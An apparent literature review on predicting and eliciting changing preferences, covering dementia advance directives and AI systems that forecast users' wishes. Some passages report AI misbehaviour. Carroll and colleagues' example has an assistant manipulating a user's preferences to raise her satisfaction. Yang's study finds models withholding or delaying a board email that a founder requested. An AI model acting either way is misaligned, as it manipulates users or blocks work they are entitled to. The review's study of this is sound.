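Researchers have also tested videos on people who may have to make decisions for someone else. Brandt, Quimby and colleagues (2025), in *Planning Ahead with Care*, randomly assigned 130 caregivers of people with dementia to hear an educational script, either alone or with a video, to improve their knowledge of severe dementia and medical decisions. Caregivers have to forecast another person's feelings, and a person with advanced dementia can't later tell them whether they were right.

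Researchers might still be able to check part of what viewers learn. Trained observers could record how often residents with advanced dementia smile, cry, eat willingly or push a carer away. Viewers would predict these figures before and after the video, and researchers would compare both sets of predictions with the records. This would identify a video that left viewers with a badly distorted idea of an ordinary week, though it wouldn't reveal what the residents feel.

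### Correcting a picture or pushing an answer

A film-maker has to choose which parts of a resident's day to show. She could film a woman whose daughter is feeding her lunch with a spoon, or the same woman humming along to the radio an hour later. Both scenes would be accurate, but people who saw only the first might well give different instructions from people who saw only the second. A film about what patients can no longer do may also encourage narrow focus, the mistake the diary is supposed to correct. An adaptation exercise may instead leave people too hopeful, because it asks them to dwell on coping.

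The video and the exercise could therefore move the same person's forecast in opposite directions. If she first expects to be at 4 out of 10 with dementia, and the video lowers this to 2 while the exercise raises it to 6, they can't both have made her forecast more accurate. Yet a doctor using either one could say she was better informed.

The usual reply is that leaving a patient's idea of dementia alone also biases her answer, because she will rely on that idea even if it is badly wrong. It may come from one frightening visit to an aunt, or from a film that shows dementia as endearing forgetfulness. Doctors can leave the boxes on a directive unmarked, but they can't make her start with no idea of what dementia is like.

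This is a good argument for correcting her picture, but not for every correction. A video that replaces her aunt with a more upsetting stranger may leave her no better off. One safeguard would be to make two honest films about different residents and show each to half the viewers. If both groups gave similar answers, the choice of residents probably mattered little. If their answers differed widely, the film-maker's choice would be acting as a frame, and a doctor should show both films or neither. The choice of residents matters more as the videos spread. *The acceptability and effectiveness of eHealth interventions to support assessment and decision-making* describes a trial of care-planning videos in 360 American nursing homes, covering 12,479 residents, more than two thirds of whom had advanced dementia.

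When telling people about adaptation, it also helps to explain why patients are happier than outsiders expect. *Adaptation and illness severity* points out that a person who adapts changes her attitude to her circumstances or her way of handling them, while the circumstances stay the same. Some patients learn new skills, while others may deny that anything is wrong. Stolk and van Nooten (2005) argue in *Values for Resource Allocation Should Expose the Adaptation Process, Not the Outcome* that people who value health states for public spending decisions should know about this process. It seems right that someone writing a directive should know about it too, because if she hears only that patients are happy, she can't tell whether she would want to be happy in that way.

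### Learning from one's own record

A person could also compare her past predictions with what happened. If the woman's assistant has recorded ten occasions when she expected to feel terrible after breaking a resolution, and she felt fine on nine, she has reason to doubt her next such forecast. The economists Yves Le Yaouanq and Peter Schwardmann study this kind of learning in *Learning About One's Self*.

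People have to write the record at the time. Walsh and Ayton cite research showing that people misremember how they felt and tend to recall unusual occasions rather than typical ones. The counting experiment suggests that experience without such a record may not help much.

Feedback should work best for things that happen often, such as being hungry or tired. Few people lose a moral conviction more than once or twice in their lives, and someone can learn little about how she would feel after losing one from a record of her forecasts about snacks. Someone with bipolar disorder may be an exception, since she might learn from a record of several episodes that she always spends more than she expects.

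### From a better forecast to a better instruction

Damschroder and colleagues found that the adaptation exercise made no difference in their larger trial. They suggest that it may have changed people's predictions of what an illness would feel like without changing how much they would give up to avoid it.

This is only a guess, and one result from the same trial makes it less convincing. Respondents who expected an illness to upset them less over time also placed a higher value on life with it. If the exercise had made people expect less distress, their valuations would probably have risen at least a little. Perhaps both answers reflected temperament, with cheerful people giving higher ratings on each. Or the exercise may have been too weak to change anything.

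Diaries and feedback on past forecasts are useful mainly when people are asked to predict something. They can help people give instructions about what they want done only if those instructions depend on a forecast.

Other people's reports, videos and explanations of how patients adapt could also inform instructions directly, because they may alert a person to something she had never thought to give instructions about. A former vegetarian might tell the woman that he wishes a friend had argued with him before he changed his mind, and she might then ask the assistant to present the case against meat once before ordering any. A viewer of the dementia video might find that she minds the daughter's exhaustion more than the mother's confusion. Someone who learns how patients adapt might want doctors to treat her if she is content because she has found new things to enjoy, but not if it is because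 she no longer knows who her children are. Doctors might struggle to apply that instruction, but she could not have given it if she had heard only that patients are happier than people think.

A trial could separate these effects by asking people, before and after the exercise, both to predict how they would feel and to say what they want done. Suppose the exercise doubles the happiness a woman expects in a care home, but she still says "keep me at home". The researcher should ask whether she has other reasons for staying or doesn't believe her new forecast enough to act on it. If she changes her instruction but not her forecast, the researcher should ask what else she learned and whether she thinks he was hoping for a particular answer.

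## Tests of AI systems that ask about or predict preferences

Unlike a questionnaire, software can sometimes let people try an option before asking how much they want it. In 2008, Hui and Boutilier tested whether this changes people's answers in *Toward Experiential Utility Elicitation for Interface Customization*. They were designing a PowerPoint toolbar that guessed which font style a user wanted and offered it as an icon, so they needed to know how much people valued such help. Someone who has never used such a toolbar can only report how much she expects to like it, which Hui and Boutilier call a predicted utility, and she may like it more or less once she uses it.

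Each question offered a choice between two systems. One always showed the same kind of toolbar, while the other showed the best possible toolbar in some tasks and the worst possible one in the rest. If a user had no preference between the systems when the best toolbar appeared in 7 of 10 tasks, the first system was worth 0.7 to her on a scale from 0 to 1. Thirteen people answered after hearing descriptions and looking at screenshots. Another eight completed ten highlighting tasks with each system before answering.

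The people who had used the toolbars generally valued the help more. Hui and Boutilier believe these people's answers were closer to their true preferences, but acknowledge the experiment can't prove it. Each person was in only one of the two groups, so no one's forecast could be compared with their own experience. The groups were also very small for comparing 18 kinds of situation. The 18 averages differed significantly when taken together, but only one differed significantly on its own, which is about what chance would produce.

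Two further groups had a short training session first. Those who then only imagined the options generally valued the help less than people with no training. When the training included five questions with hands-on tasks, people's answers moved towards those of the group with full experience. Hui and Boutilier suggest that a few minutes were enough to notice the nuisance of searching through icons, but not to feel how much effort the toolbar saved. If this explanation is right, a brief trial can make a forecast worse. A weekend in a care home might do the same, because a visitor could sleep badly in a strange bed but would not have time to make a friend.

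A program can't give a woman ten trial runs of no longer caring about animals, so for a change like that it has to ask her or predict her answer from other information.

### Questions from a language model

In a study of 388 people, *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 question some participants for five minutes about one of three subjects: which articles they liked to read, when it is right to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead. Everyone then judged new cases, and GPT-4 tried to predict their judgments from the conversation or the paragraph.

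The conversations led to better predictions than the paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons, or 7 when the score also rewarded speed. The differences for the bread were small enough to be chance. Predictions about the email addresses seemed slightly worse with the paragraph than with no information. This may be noise, but some people had written rules that they didn't follow. One wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk and later accepted one ending in .edu.

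Li and colleagues scored the predictions by treating this person's later judgment as right and the earlier rule as wrong. This seems fair for email addresses. But a woman who writes "no meat" and then says yes to a chicken sandwich may have written exactly what she meant. Treating her latest judgment as the correct answer assumes that it should override what she wrote. The judgments also came only minutes after the questions, so the experiment tested how well GPT-4 had learned what people wanted that day.

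Longer questioning doesn't necessarily help. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) reports on 46 people who each spent an hour answering a language model's questions. A model given the transcripts predicted their decisions on matters of value no better than a model that knew nothing about them, and no better than guessing the majority's answer. The sample was small but large enough to rule out an improvement of more than about three percentage points. The transcripts did help a model identify people's personality types. Li's participants had answered questions about the kind of case they later judged, which may be why five minutes of questions helped more than an hour-long interview.

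Because interviews are slow and expensive, some researchers replace the person with another program. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025), a trained model asked up to ten questions, and a simulated user looked up the answers in a fixed profile, replying "No Preference" if the profile didn't contain one. The model was scored on how closely it could reconstruct the profile. This is a cheap way to test whether the questions cover enough topics, but a fixed profile can't include a forecast that later proves wrong. If asked what should happen if she stops caring about animals, the simulated user would reply "No Preference" unless the profile already contained an answer. Li and colleagues also tried simulated people, and found that they were good substitutes for real people on articles and email addresses but not on the ethics of stealing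 bread.

A conversation might also change the preferences it is supposed to discover. Li's team looked for this and found no sign of it, since people who had talked to GPT-4 judged the new cases much as the others did. But five minutes of conversation is a short time to change anyone's mind. *The What, When and Why of AI Use in Online Preference Elicitation* (Brooksby and Morozova, 2025) registers an experiment that lets people consult a chatbot while they make choices about risk, waiting and sharing money. Its summary describes a noticeable effect on the less intuitive tasks and on those where the chatbot could suggest a particular number, but the registration contains no supporting data.

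### Who should get the kidney

Few researchers have questioned the same people repeatedly and measured how their changing answers affect an AI's predictions. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) did this in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asking participants which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, including how many children they had, how much they used to drink and how many years of life they stood to gain. Participants judged 60 pairs per session, in up to five sessions over about two weeks. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session. The results cover the 404 people who completed at least three sessions.

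On average, people departed from their own usual answer between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair of patients. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. Two answers from the same person would differ more often than this. If someone departs from her usual answer at random 20 per cent of the time, her answers on two occasions will differ 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32 per cent of the time. By comparison, 19 per cent of the cancer patients in Jabbarian's study gave a different answer about their own care a month later. But the kidney researchers had deliberately made some pairs difficult, and their participants had no personal stake in the choice.

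Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers from each session, to estimate how much weight they gave each feature. They then checked how often models from different sessions agreed about new pairs. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (correlation −0.12). Sixty answers give a rough estimate of eight weights, so the models would have disagreed somewhat even if nobody had changed. But the estimates should be equally rough whether sessions were two days apart or ten, so the decline suggests that at least some people had begun to decide differently.

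The effect on AI predictions was larger. The researchers compared people whose answers and fitted models were both relatively stable with people for whom both were relatively unstable. When they trained a program on each person's own choices, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. The gap was only 5 points with a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's choices together, but this program was less accurate for both groups. A program trained on a single session also tended to get worse for people in the unstable group as they answered more questions.

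Some of these errors must come from inconsistency in people's answers. If a person departs from her usual answer about a pair of options a fifth of the time for no discernible reason, no program can predict that answer correctly more than 80 per cent of the time. A better program would help only if her changes followed some pattern.

Some people did change in a pattern, relying on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired and looked only at the children and the drinking, or they may have worked out, after a hundred or more pairs, that little else mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues think an AI should generally ignore a change caused by tiredness and follow one that comes from people learning what matters to them. They point out that choices alone don't show which has happened, so they recommend collecting people's reasons as well.

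They also ask whether an AI should follow the earlier preference, the later one or some combination of the two, but leave this open. Participants could have helped to answer this question. A researcher might have asked in the first session, "If you choose differently next week, which choice should the AI follow?" One person might say the later choice, because she will have thought about it more. Another might say the first, because by the fifth session he will be clicking through to get paid. Both would be giving instructions about what to do if their preferences change, and an AI that only predicted their next choice would miss those instructions.

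### Choosing between two whole lives

Other systems try to predict what people would say without asking them. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and a sample of Americans the same pairs of life stories. Each story described a person's work, family, friendships and death in a few paragraphs. The researchers varied details such as income and age at death, and asked, "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" The main results draw on 29,748 choices by 2,907 people. GPT-5.4 made its choices before the researchers published any of this work, so it couldn't simply have repeated their findings.

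The table gives rates of agreement, which for GPT-5.4 follow from the correlations in the paper.

| Who chose | Agreed with a random person about the same pair | Chose the same life when asked again |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 61% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4, answering at once | 66% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning first | 68% | 94% |

GPT-5.4 was therefore a better guide to a stranger's choice than another person was, partly because people are inconsistent. GPT-5.4 also seems to choose as a typical American would, and the typical choice is the best guess about someone you know nothing about. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.4 picked the life that most people truly preferred in 86 to 92 per cent of pairs.

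GPT-5.4 was much less useful for telling individuals apart. After allowing for careless answers, the researchers estimate that about a fifth of people prefer the less popular life in an average pair, so a program that always identified the majority's preference would be wrong about that fifth. Telling GPT-5.4 a person's age, sex and family situation made no meaningful difference, nor did adding their answers to eight questions about their attitudes to money, work, risk and living longer. People made the same choice as they had four weeks earlier 74 per cent of the time, so asking a person once still seems to work better than asking GPT-5.4.

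The researchers also calculated how much income people and GPT-5.4 would give up for a longer life, or to avoid hardship at work. When GPT-5.4 answered at once, its valuations were within 50 per cent of people's. When it reasoned first, it predicted choices slightly better, but its valuations differed from people's by 50 to 150 per cent. When it answered at once, the order of the two stories also swayed its answers about five times as much as people's, and in the opposite direction.

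None of the people in this experiment had led either of the lives they were choosing between. They judged each life by their current preferences, but under Bricker's rule, each life should be judged by the preferences they would have while leading it. His would-be philosopher would have turned down the story of the teacher in Wyoming. That would have been a mistake on the figures used earlier, but a program that made the same choice for him would have counted as accurate.

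### Feelings about money and games sold in bundles

Predicting how an outcome will feel might help an assistant advise people about choices like these. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked ten language models to rate how good or bad it would feel to win or lose sums between 20 pence and £12. When the models rated each sum separately, most gave stronger ratings to gains than to equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash put large gains at the top of the scale and large losses only about halfway to the bottom. In an earlier experiment with the same kind of gamble, people rated gains and losses about equally.

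These ratings depended on how the researchers asked for them. When two of the models also rated all the sums together in one list, their ratings were almost proportional to the money, and the extra weight on gains disappeared in one model and reversed in the other. Marks and Vollberg conclude that the models form their valuations when asked, much as Slovic argued people do.

This study had no human participants, so it compared the models' ratings only with published results about people in general, not with any individual's forecasts or later feelings. The models were also asked to answer as if they were participants. They might do better if asked how a particular user would feel, which Marks and Vollberg suggest testing. For now, they consider such ratings an unreliable substitute for people's own forecasts. An assistant that relied on these ratings could give different advice about a care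 home depending on whether it had rated the home alone or alongside the woman's own house.

Li and Zhao (2023), in *Probe*, tried to measure each user's forecasting error instead of copying it. They used records from Steam, an online video game shop, where a customer who wants one game can often buy a bundle that includes it for a little more money. The bundle is worth buying only if she will want the other games later. If her excitement about games today makes her overestimate how much she will want them, she will buy too many bundles.

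Probe represents this error with an exponent on the true probability. Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance that a customer will need the extra game. If the exponent is 1, she judges the chance correctly, but if it is 0.5, she acts as though the chance were 50 per cent, the square root of 0.25. The program estimates the exponents from past purchases, partly for each customer and partly for each game, and uses them to predict whether a customer will choose the bundle or the single game.

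Probe scored 0.709 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines how many bundle purchases a program finds with how often it is right when it predicts one. The best rival method scored 0.689, and a version of Probe that gave customers no bias scored 0.569. Li and Zhao take the gap between Probe and its no-bias version as evidence that customers have projection bias. They also conclude that the bias varies from person to person, because versions that gave every customer the same bias scored only 0.570.

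The scores don't establish either claim, because nobody measured what the customers later wanted. Li and Zhao estimated the true chance of needing the extra games from how often customers in general bought the bundle instead of the single game. A customer who buys many bundles and plays every game in them would look biased just because she wants more games than average. Fitting the program to each customer separately would improve its predictions whether she was mistaken or simply wanted more games.

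Steam's data could have provided a better test. They include how long each customer played each game, which Li and Zhao used only to guess which game in a bundle she had originally wanted. If customers with low exponents had left the other games in their bundles unplayed, that would have been good evidence of a forecasting error. (Even then, some people like owning games they never play.)

Li and Zhao suggest that a shop could use its estimates to target bundle promotions at the customers with the strongest bias. An assistant working for a customer could use the same estimate to warn her, for example, that she hasn't opened the last three games she bought in such promotions.

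### Learning from people who misjudge

Scoring a program against what people say they would want rewards it for repeating their mistakes. In Sackett and Torrance's figures, the public valued life on dialysis at 0.39, while patients valued it at 0.56. A program that learned the public's value would get a perfect score against the public, and one that learned the patients' value would be marked down by 0.17, even though it might give a healthy woman a more accurate forecast of how she would value life on dialysis.

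Language models learn from patients' memoirs and forum posts, and from what healthy people write about their fears, as well as from surveys. Abdel Haq and colleagues argue that such writing may sometimes reveal more about what people value than their behaviour does. But they can't yet tell whether a model has learned people's preferences or their systematic errors, so they propose testing models in cases where researchers already know how people's answers go wrong. Dialysis would be a good test case. A researcher could ask a model how patients feel from day to day, and see whether its answer is closer to the mood records that Riis and Ubel collected from patients or to what healthy people expected.

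Models may also learn answers that people made up on the spot. Companies train language models partly on human ratings of their replies, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that raters often construct a preference when the question is ambiguous or concerns values, so a different prompt could have produced a different rating. The paper infers this from research on people and does not test raters. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports that the preferences researchers obtain from language models depend on the form of the question and on the model. This fits the first paper's argument, but a model could be inconsistent for many other reasons. The second paper notes that nobody has yet put its questions to people, who might do no better.

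These problems are most serious for software that predicts the treatment wishes of patients who can no longer speak for themselves. Such a program might use the stated wishes of similar people, or things the patient has written, to estimate what she would want. The idea has reached the market or is close to it. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, one of Keswani's co-authors on the kidney study, founded and owns a company called Patient Preference Predictors.

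Developers can't ask an unconscious patient whether a program predicted her preferences correctly. They can test the program on people who are still able to answer, but most of those people are imagining an illness they don't have. In Halpern's trials, many patients seem to have accepted whichever option was already marked on the advance directive form. A program trained on one hospital's directives could therefore predict them very well but have learned mainly which option the hospital had marked.

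Developers could improve the program's forecasts of how a patient would feel by training it on reports from people who have the illness, at least if patients and healthy people use the rating scale in the same way. But these people have adapted to the illness, and some may have changed their values in the process. A woman who wrote that she would not want dialysis even if she were happy on it has already allowed for what they would tell her. If the program overrode her because of their answers, it would be following their preferences, or a forecast of hers, instead of her instruction.

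### Conversations with a simulated future self

*Future You* (2024), by Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues, describes a chatbot meant to give people a better picture of their future. The user describes her present life and her hopes, and a language model answers as though it were her several decades later. After a short conversation, people reported less anxiety and a stronger sense of connection with their future selves.

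Neither result shows that the chatbot resembles the person the user will become. The chatbot builds the older self from what the user says today, so it is likely to share the user's present goals. A 25-year-old vegetarian would probably talk to a simulated 60-year-old who is still happily vegetarian, and become even surer that she will never change. Researchers would have to wait decades to compare the chatbot with the real 60-year-old, though they could learn something sooner by simulating people six months ahead and comparing the simulations with the real people then.

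A chatbot could instead play the user's future self after she has changed her mind. It might explain that she started eating chicken during an illness, found that she no longer minded, and now thinks she was too hard on herself at 25. The user could then say what she wants done in that case. Most instruction questions don't give her a particular change to consider. But her answer could depend on how the story is written. If the chatbot said she gave in because her husband kept complaining about vegetarian meals, she might give the opposite instruction. As with the films about dementia, it would be worth showing people more than one version.

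People may also be too quick to assume that an AI would choose as they do. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), Kevin He, Ran Shorrer and Mengjia Xia had people make a series of economic choices and predict what an AI would choose on behalf of a human user. The average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what the AI chose. Individuals also tended to expect the AI to choose something like what they had chosen themselves.

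This could affect how people answer an instruction question. A woman who tells her assistant to use its judgment when she asks for meat again may mean "do what I would do", and believe that it will. Like the dialysis patients who gave their doctors complete leeway, she is trusting someone else to decide, but she may be wrong about how her assistant would decide. Before recording her answer, the assistant could tell her what it would do, such as order the chicken without comment, and ask whether she wants that.

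None of these researchers tested a system on instructions for changed preferences. Hui and Boutilier compared imagined use with actual use, and Keswani's team followed people whose answers changed, but neither asked participants what should happen if their preferences changed. The other studies tested whether systems could match judgments made at about the same time, a fixed profile, past purchases or what people said about imaginary lives. A program could do well on all of these tests and still fail to predict whether a woman who asks for chicken in April wants it ordered or wants to be reminded first of what she said in January.

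## How an AI assistant could ask, and how far it could act on the answers

An assistant that can't predict what she wants could ask her in January, although she has probably never thought about it. A *one-step hypothetical* is a short question that leads someone to consider a new situation and judge it on the spot. In *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, Armstrong (2019) imagines an AI using such questions to find out what a person would pay for a small violin. He wants AI systems to learn people's values without changing them. The questions should therefore be short, and each should be the first the person hears in a given period, such as a week, so that her answer stays close to her initial reaction. Nobody can ask one person thousands of first questions, so the AI would have to estimate most of the answers.

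In the violin example, the imagined answers average about 5.5, but they differ between morning, midday and evening, and they change when the question truthfully describes the violin as handmade. The AI could take the average, or it could decide that the person is more truly herself in the evening. It would also have to decide whether she cares about handmade things or only briefly liked the word. Armstrong thinks these choices depend on her *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about her own preferences.

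A real assistant would get only one or two answers before the questions changed her attitude to the violin. A commenter on the post objected that people's opinions usually improve when they think for longer, so perhaps we should distrust the first answer instead. The woman's second answer about chicken may be both better considered than her first and more influenced by the assistant.

Another reader asked whether these questions reveal a hidden preference or force a choice that the person later sticks to for consistency. Armstrong replied that they do a bit of both. He expects the answers to contradict one another more than answers to everyday questions do, but not to be random.

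He also points out that many meta-preferences are conditional. Someone may want to adopt a philosophical position if she hears a very convincing argument for it, or to abandon a cause if it leads to disaster. The woman could give an instruction in the same form: "Order the chicken if an argument has changed my mind, but remind me if I'm just tired." This specifies the cause of the change, which "if you change your mind" leaves her to imagine. However, in April the assistant would have to find out which condition applied, and its main evidence would be her own account, given when she wants chicken.

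Conditional answers don't remove forecasting errors. Armstrong discusses someone who wants apples today and will want oranges tomorrow, but wrongly believes he will still want apples. If he is asked today about tomorrow, he will say apples. Armstrong accepts this as a known problem with one-step hypotheticals and a strong practical reason to assess preferences over time. In theory, a meta-preference such as "I want to follow my different tastes at different times" would get him oranges even if his forecast was wrong. It wouldn't work for someone who would object to the change in his preferences.

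### Two answers that agree

An assistant might try to check the woman's instruction by asking twice in different words. In January it asks, "If you ask for meat in the spring, should I refuse?" Later it asks, "If you ask for meat in the spring, should I order it?" Suppose the right answer is the instruction she would give if she pictured April correctly. Suppose also that the assistant initially considers "refuse" and "order" equally likely to be right, and that she answers each question correctly with probability 0.7.

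If her errors are independent, say because she sometimes misreads a question, out of 100 women like her, 49 will be right both times, 9 wrong both times, and 42 will contradict themselves. Of the 58 whose two answers agree, 49 are right, so agreement raises the assistant's confidence to 49 ÷ 58, or about 0.84.

Now suppose her errors come from underestimating her craving in April. She will underestimate it equally however the assistant words the question. Seventy of the 100 women will be right both times and 30 will be wrong both times. None will contradict herself, so the assistant's confidence stays at 0.7.

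For cases between these extremes, let *c* be the chance that the second answer repeats the first, with the answers otherwise independent. If the two answers agree, the assistant's confidence in them is then (0.49 + 0.21*c*) ÷ (0.58 + 0.42*c*), which is about 0.75 when *c* is one half. Asking more often doesn't help with an error that the answers share. Ten independent answers that agreed would make the assistant almost certain, but ten answers based on one bad forecast would still leave its confidence at 0.7.

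The accuracy of 0.7 is invented, and nobody knows the true figure for instructions like hers. But the example shows that rewording mainly catches misreadings and framing effects. If the assistant can ask only one more question before it starts to influence her, it would do better to look for evidence with a different source of error. It could check how her past forecasts turned out, or find out how former vegetarians felt when they went back to eating meat.

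### When the assistant can change what she wants

Most assistants do more than ask questions. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) begins with a case much like the grocery example. Alice, for the sake of her health, tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. In a more worrying version, developers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction. It has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well, so it does that, and she ends up eating badly but satisfied.

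Their model extends the Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions. At each step the AI takes an action, the world changes with certain probabilities, and a reward function scores the result. The AI looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. Normally the reward function stays fixed. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change her state.

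In one of their examples, Diana is lying tired on the couch. Her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which will energise her, or leave her alone, in which case she will stay tired.

| | Score when Diana is tired | Score when Diana is energised |
|---|---|---|
| Leave her alone | 10 | −100 |
| Nudge her | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the AI scores each step by how she feels at the time. Over two steps, nudging her scores −100 + 100 = 0, and leaving her alone scores 20. Over three steps, nudging her scores 100 and leaving her alone scores 30, so an AI that plans three steps ahead will nudge her against her present wish.

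The same scores apply to Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories until an AI exposes him to them and he becomes a believer. Many people would accept nudging Diana but not converting Bob. A formula that uses only the scores can't treat the two cases differently.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of what an AI should maximise.

| Notion | Whose scores count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
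| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards the AI for making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Permits any change that leaves her pleased |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in old preferences or make her later self miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The person she would have been without the AI | Can still push her into a life she dislikes |
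| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the AI may not alter how her preferences develop | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step ahead | Misses later harm, as with clickbait |
| Privileged reward | Whichever version of her the designer considers right | Somebody has to choose that version |
| ParetoUD | Every version she could become, each with a veto | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |

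Initial reward comes closest to following an advance instruction, because it scores everything by the preferences the person had at the start. Privileged reward would have the same effect if the designer chose the woman's January self, while ParetoUD would give that self only a veto.

However, initial reward can't represent every instruction, because it gives an action the same score whatever the person wants by then. This suits Bricker's young author but not his diner, whose wish for dessert lapses once he is full. It also can't represent "order the chicken if an argument has changed my mind". Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that people in their model can express wishes about influence only indirectly, and they suggest letting reward functions score the change from one set of preferences to another. Their general framework allows this because it can score a whole history that includes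 the person's cognitive states.

Initial reward also fails in a case they adapt from Parfit. Derek longs to be a poet but does nothing about it, and an AI could motivate him. Once he becomes a poet, he hates it, but if the AI is judged by his original ambition, it should keep encouraging him forever.

ParetoUD avoids this by requiring that every version of the person do at least as well as if the AI did nothing. In four of Carroll and colleagues' five examples, this means the AI does nothing. In the fifth, even ParetoUD allows the AI to make a man anxious about dehydration so that he drinks more.

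It isn't clear what would count as doing nothing for the grocery assistant. If it means leaving the chicken off the order, the assistant is carrying out the January instruction. If it means what would have happened without the assistant, she would have gone to the shop and bought the chicken herself.

These toy examples use invented scores, so they show that each notion can fail, but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no straightforward solution, though they remain cautiously optimistic because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that an assistant should aim to meet the standards of a good assistant instead of matching preferences. This seems sensible, but someone still has to decide what those standards require in the chicken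 example.

### Limits on influence

Because doing nothing always passes ParetoUD, Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, expect that rule to recommend it too often. They think AI systems will inevitably affect what people want, so they propose limits on how. An AI may try to improve someone's well-being as long as it meets five conditions:

- It doesn't create too much conflict between her immediate wants and her longer-term goals and values.
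- She endorses the result when she looks back on it.
- It doesn't shift her preferences too far or too fast, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline.
- It doesn't make the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it favours keeping her options open.

The condition about looking back has the same weakness as Thaler and Sunstein's test for nudges, because a change can itself lead the person to approve of it. The limit on how far preferences may shift is meant to catch some of these cases, but it could conflict with the condition on accuracy. If a woman dreads care homes because she wrongly believes that nobody there is ever happy, correcting her might change her preferences a great deal. Kanwal and Tran don't specify how large a shift is permitted or which baseline to use, and they haven't tested the proposal on anyone.

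Old preferences can also hinder change. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulate a population in which everyone has an AI assistant. At each step, the assistant's record of its user's values moves a fraction λ of the way towards her current values. The assistant also pulls her values back towards its record. If λ is 0.1 and her values change once and then stay fixed, the record covers about half the distance in seven steps. When the assistant's pull is strong and its record is slow to update, people can get stuck with values that no longer suit their society. Faster updating partly offsets this.

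An instruction that nobody ever reviews is like a record with λ set to 0. But the simulation contains no real users, and it assumes that people do better when their values fit the society around them, which implies that a vegetarian in a town of meat-eaters would be better off giving up vegetarianism.

Developers also have little way of checking whether an assistant stops following an old preference when it should. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents with lasting memories, reports that tests of how agents handle preferences reward them for following what users have said, and that none gives credit to an agent that correctly declines to apply a preference that no longer applies.

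Some models already put an old position ahead of a new request. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) had six models discuss with a simulated founder whether to take a company public. The founder, who had never asked the models to hold him to anything, then decided to keep the company private and asked for an email telling the board. In 90 attempts, the models wrote the requested email only 9 times, withheld it 45 times, and wrote one that merely paused or delayed the plan 36 times.

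### Four ways to handle the chicken

Suppose that in January the woman says, "If I ask for meat in the spring, don't order it." In April she asks for a chicken for Saturday.

| What the assistant does | When it works best | What it can cost her |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the January instruction | She foresaw this wish, and a correct forecast would not have changed her instruction | A dinner she has good reason to want |
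| Follows the April request | Her January wish was meant to lapse, or she has since thought better of it | Help in the very situation she asked for it |
| Asks again | The reason for the change is unclear and she can explain it | Time, and perhaps her resolve |
| Places an order she can cancel until Friday | The wish may pass and waiting is cheap | Delay, or a false sense that nothing is settled |

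Some evidence from people who have asked for this sort of help supports following the January instruction. In one of the public accounts Yang collected, a programmer who wanted to learn told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code for him. When he later asked for a complete piece, the assistant declined, and he was delighted. This is one anecdote, and other people may have been annoyed by similar refusals. The surveys on advance directives suggest that people differ greatly in how strictly they want others to follow their instructions. Keswani and colleagues expect users to lose trust in an AI that misses legitimate changes in their preferences.

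Following the April request respects what she wants now, but that preference may not be settled either. Yang also gave 360 Americans a simulated investment in a start-up. They worked with a scripted assistant to write a letter supporting it. After another investor pulled out, they withdrew too and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. Among those whose assistant simply wrote the letter, 43 per cent later said they would rather suspend the investment than cancel it.

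In the same experiment, asking first made people less likely to send a letter. When the assistant wrote the letter at once, 88.3 per cent of people sent it. When it first asked whether they wanted to hear its view or go straight ahead, only 60.7 per cent sent one. Every letter sent was the cancellation the person had requested. Some of the people who didn't send one may have reconsidered, and some may just have been put off by the extra step. We can't tell from the experiment whether they were better off. None of the people in the experiment had left an advance instruction.

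An assistant can use rough numbers to decide whether to ask another question. Suppose the woman loses 4 points if the assistant wrongly refuses the chicken, 3 if it wrongly orders it, and 1 if it asks, which always produces the right answer. If the assistant is 70 per cent confident in her January instruction, the expected loss is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 points from refusing, 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 from ordering and 1 from asking, so it should ask. If it had mistaken two answers with a shared error for independent ones, it would be 84 per cent confident. It would then calculate an expected loss of only 0.16 × 4 = 0.64 points from refusing, and would refuse without asking.

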